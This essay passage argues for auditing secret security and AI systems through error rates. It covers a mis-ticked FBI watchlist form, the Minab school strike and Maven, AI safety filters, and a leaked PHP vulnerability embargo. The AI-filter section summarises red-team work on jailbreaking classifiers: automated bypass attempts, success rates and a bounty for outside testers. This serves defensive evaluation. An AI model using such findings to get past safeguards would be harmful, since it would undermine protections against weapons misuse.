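Rivals could learn from a company's source code, training data or detailed design, but they can't copy a model from its recall. A vendor might still argue that a poor error rate is a trade secret, since customers would pay less if they knew it. But the vendor would lose that money because its customers were better informed, and informing them is a large part of the reason for disclosure.

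A harder objection is that companies may search less if they must report whatever they find. Anthropic attracted criticism by reading its old transcripts and publishing what it found, while a company that never looked would have nothing to report. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by requiring companies to search as well as report, and by letting regulators pick some of the transcripts or decisions at random. A company that hadn't looked would then risk the regulator finding a problem first.

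## What can be checked when secrecy protects security?

A government that keeps a security system secret may be protecting the system's rule, the data and sources behind the rule, or the record of the system's mistakes. At an airport, the rule might list the reasons for stopping a passenger, and a source might be an informant. The error record might show how many of the passengers stopped last year were harmless.

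Rules are kept secret because people who know them can game them. Sources need protection even if the rule is public, because exposure can get an informant killed, and a suspect who learns of a phone tap will stop using the phone. Neither reason for secrecy applies directly to a count of past mistakes. Someone who learns that 300 of 1,000 stopped passengers were harmless still doesn't know why guards stopped them or who gave the guards their names.

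### Can an error rate help an adversary?

It can if it reveals how much the system misses. Suppose a smuggler makes $1,000 on each parcel that gets past a scanner and loses $2,000 on each one it catches. If the scanner's recall is r, the smuggler's average profit per parcel is

1,000(1 − r) − 2,000r = 1,000 − 3,000r

The smuggler loses $800 a parcel when the scanner's recall is 60% but gains $400 when it is 20%. If recall has fallen from 60% to 20% without smugglers knowing, publishing the new figure would reveal to them that smuggling is now profitable. But the public also has most reason to want the figure when recall has fallen.

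A detailed breakdown would help smugglers more, because it could show them which kind of parcel to send. Fixing a flaw can also reveal it. Fastly, a company that delivers and protects websites, argues in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that attackers can compare software before and after a fix to work out what was wrong with it.

A gang that has sent 50 parcels and lost ten can already roughly estimate the scanner's recall, the share of contraband it catches, so secrecy mostly keeps the figure from newcomers and the public. False alarms, in which staff open an innocent person's parcel, don't affect the smuggler's profit, and nobody can work out recall from the number of false alarms without also knowing how much contraband is in the post.

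An operator can usually publish how many false alarms its system raises without helping an adversary. It has a better case for waiting to publish how many cases the system misses, at least until it has repaired the system, but that does not justify withholding the number from a cleared auditor.

### The wrong boxes on an FBI form

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in California, filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form listed six security databases, with instructions to tick the ones she should *not* be added to. Kelley instead ticked the four he wanted her in and left the other two blank, which put her on the no-fly list and a border inspection list. These details come from the court record in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, which the Department of Justice later filed with the Supreme Court.

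Nobody told Ibrahim she had been listed, because people on American watchlists get no formal notice. On 2 January 2005 she went to San Francisco airport, still recovering from surgery and needing a wheelchair. The airline found her name on the no-fly list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours.

Around that time, the Terrorist Screening Center, which runs the central watchlist database, decided that she should not be on the no-fly list and removed her. She had been on it for about two months. The government corrected the mistake despite the secrecy once the arrest drew attention to it, but secrecy hid the cause of the listing for years.

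Ibrahim filed an official complaint in March 2005. A year later the government wrote to her that it had changed any records that needed correcting, without saying whether hers were among them. By then she had sued. Her lawyers learned her watchlist history only in May 2013, after a judge ordered the government to disclose it. Kelley didn't discover his mistake until they questioned him that September, almost nine years after he made it.

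Meanwhile, the government had removed her from the central database in 2006, restored her in March 2007, and removed her again that May. In 2009 it put her back under a secret exception to its own standard of suspicion, although it conceded at trial that she had never been a threat.

It is harder to say how much of this happened because Kelley checked the wrong boxes. The day after Ibrahim's arrest, a visa official described a stack of pending visa revocations, including hers, as containing "virtually no derogatory information". The official decided that an open investigation was reason enough to revoke the visas, because asking each agent for the reasons would take too long. Ibrahim lost her visa that month. But Kelley had meant to put her on the visa-screening list, so she might have lost it even if he had filled in the form correctly. The trial judge, William Alsup, said only that Ibrahim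 reasonably suspected a connection.

The staff who handled complaints reviewed existing records and did no new fieldwork. They could find that a listing had too little evidence behind it, but they couldn't learn that Kelley had meant the opposite of what was on the form without someone asking him.

Alsup examined the disputed documents one by one, mostly without Ibrahim's lawyers present. He let the government withhold nearly all the classified ones but rejected most of its other claims of secrecy. The trial used no classified information, though he sent the press and public out of the courtroom at least ten times.

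His ruling in January 2014 allowed the government to keep its watchlists secret until it acted against someone, because warning everyone on them would help terrorists. But he wrote that revealing Kelley's error "could not and has not betrayed any worthwhile methods or sources". He ordered the government to correct the error in every database it might have reached.

Even then, the public got the ruling with parts blacked out. Techdirt's *Court Says FBI Agent's Wrong Checkmark Put Woman On No Fly List* (2014) quotes the passage about the form with gaps in it. The version later filed with the Supreme Court shows that the missing words were the names of the other databases.

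The two sides disagree about why the truth took so long to come out. Ibrahim's lawyers, Katyal and Field (2019), told the Supreme Court that the government knew early on that her listing was a mistake. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2019) answers that the trial judge had found no bad faith, although an appeals court had since set that finding aside. Some of the delay can be explained without bad faith. Once the government had lifted the no-fly listing, it had little reason to look for the cause of the mistake, and Ibrahim, who did have a reason, couldn't see the form.

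An expert witness for Ibrahim, writing in Just Security, pointed out that courts would face harder cases than one in which the government admits an obvious mistake. If the government still thinks a passenger is dangerous, explaining why could expose a source. Alsup suggested that a general summary might be enough in such cases, but he accepted that even a summary might sometimes reveal too much.

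One lawsuit also can't show how many other entries are wrong. An inspector with clearance could draw 500 names at random and ask the agents who nominated them what they had intended and why. If 25 entries were mistakes, the inspector could publish an error rate of 5% without helping any terrorist find out whether he was on the list. The same method couldn't estimate how many dangerous people are missing from the list, because they are so rare that a random sample of passengers would almost certainly contain none.

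### What is known about the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon investigated but has not published its findings, so the fullest account comes from anonymous officials involved in the inquiry.

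By their account, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left staff little time to check each one.

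The officials also said that some staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data to help the military choose targets and coordinate attacks. Some staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it is unclear why.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. A person familiar with the company's work told the newspaper that Palantir has since added a feature that looks for such faults and has already found some. That doesn't show that the original version malfunctioned, since a product can work as designed and still lack a useful check.

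Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon told the Los Angeles Times that the strike was still under investigation and declined to say more.

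None of these statements establishes that AI caused the strike. Maven may have passed on a bad database entry that staff would have accepted anyway. It may also have made the target look more reliable than it was, or sped up the work so much that people skipped checks they would otherwise have made. To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would need to know what Maven displayed about the site, how old the images were, and how long each person spent reviewing them.

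Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which didn't show the school. Images that old would date from around 2019, yet commercial images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The military's images may have been slightly older or less clear, but outsiders can't check whether they were.

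If the officials are right about the database, the entry stayed the same while the site changed, which is a form of drift. Anyone could have bought images showing a playground at the site. But nobody outside the military knew the site was on a target list, so no outsider could have pointed out the error.

### Who can inspect a targeting system?

The Pentagon had teams that looked for civilians near proposed targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and US Central Command, which carried out the strike, went from ten such staff to one. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that no one on these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and it's unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

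Some Palantir employees with high-level security clearances work at Central Command's headquarters, but their job is to keep the software running, not to audit it. The inquiry has the access it needs, but the admiral in charge of Central Command ordered it, so people outside his command need to be able to check its conclusions.

The Pentagon's inspector general and the armed services committees in Congress can examine classified material. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into a strike on a school in Iran, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon hadn't released it by 26 November. Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six* reports that Democrats plan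 wide-ranging investigations of the war when they take control of Congress in January.

The Army handled another inquiry from the same war differently. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, the Army briefed their families and gave them a report of nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them fully redacted, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army concluded that it had made every effort to prevent the deaths, but some soldiers' sworn statements in the report contradict this. The families could see the disagreement because they received evidence as well as the conclusion.

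The Pentagon could release a similar version of the Minab report. It could also publish how many of the first 1,000 targets were chosen using images more than a year old. Iran might use that figure to judge how closely the United States watches its bases, which is a fair reason to withhold it during the war. The date of the last image of the school is much less sensitive, because the public already knows where the missiles landed.

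### Filters on AI models

AI developers also have adversaries, but some developers publish error rates. They use programs called classifiers to score how likely a conversation is to help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and they block the conversation if the score exceeds a threshold. Developers withhold the exact threshold because it would show people how far they could go without being blocked. Like a secret lending rule, this secrecy also hurts honest people. If a filter blocks a student's harmless biology question, the student can't tell why.

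*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports two kinds of error rate, neither of which reveals the classifiers' blocking threshold. In a test of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around a model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers also raised the share of ordinary conversations that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

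The 4.4% is an average over attempts that a program wrote, so it isn't the chance that a skilled and persistent person would succeed. To test whether such a person could, Anthropic also invited outside testers, gave them ten forbidden questions, and offered a reward to anyone who could get the model to answer them all. The testers had to work out for themselves how the filter behaved.

Government testers see more than the public does. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic describes giving American and British government testers versions of its models with and without safeguards, design documents, and the classifiers' scores. With this access, they could look for weaknesses that a member of the public would be unlikely to find, and report them privately.

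Nobody can publish the filter's recall in real use, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations it misses. Random checks work for benefit fraud but are little help with this. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 3% chance of containing at least one. Developers have to rely on planted tests, which cover only the kinds of attack that testers thought of. The 2025 figures are also too old to show how well today's filters work.

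Filters can also hinder defenders, because a security researcher may need to show that an attack works before anyone will fix the flaw. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two versions. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This gives a head start to the people most likely to repair a flaw.

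### Telling the people who can fix it first

Software security has a similar custom for flaws. Whoever finds one tells the developers privately, and they agree on a date for publishing it. Companies that distribute the software get the fix early so they can have it ready by that date, when everyone publishes together. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* notes that these agreements aren't legally binding and work only because the participants want them to.

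In October 2026 one of these agreements broke down. It concerned two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a server without a password.

@IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that one of PHP's developers noticed signs of a vulnerability in 2024, but the team didn't repair it then. Nobody had yet found a way to exploit it, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the developers couldn't agree on one. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The developers then made the repair their top priority, and later called the delay an organisational failure.

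They planned to publish the fix on 22 October. Most of the times below come from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), and the first entry comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on a decoy server run by Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on forums and social media |
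| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers announce the coming fix and move it forward a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of a working attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company with early access to the fix, releases it to the public |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers publish the fix and the details |

One of the people who posted the reference numbers later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. People can easily pass on a secret without passing on the embargo. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker of 17 October learned of the flaws. The source may have been an earlier leak, but two teams had reported the same cause on the same day in August, so a third could have found it too.

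Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release, saying he had consulted other researchers and made the fix available to everyone, not just customers. PHP's developers objected that attackers could study the fix for six hours while most users were still waiting to receive one. The early release could have protected some users and exposed others, but nobody has shown which effect was larger.

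The official release set off far more attacks than the leak did. Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. Staged disclosure can't prevent such a surge, but it means a fix is available when the surge begins.

Server owners still had only a day's notice. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) shows that the announcement gave them a time and a severity score but not which versions were at risk. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. About three weeks later, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, and one consultant told ITPro that the real problem had been poor information,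 which left people unable to judge their risk.

That count soon looked too low. By 19 November, a security firm had identified dozens of compromised firewalls, and more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the fix, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

By contrast, when PHP had a less dangerous flaw, its developers told the public on 23 October which setting to switch off, almost four weeks before the fix came out. An attack needed an unusual combination of settings, and users could protect themselves without waiting for the fix.

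Someone who discovers a kind of fraud that a benefit agency's rule misses could also tell the agency first and the public later. Fewer people would need to know than in PHP's case, because the agency can change its own rule without waiting for millions of server owners. But the discoverer should set a publication date at the start, or the agency could delay the repair, as PHP's developers did in 2024. Once the developers had a working attack, they needed 71 days to fix the flaw. An agency may need longer, because it has to investigate enough claims of the new kind to refit its rule.
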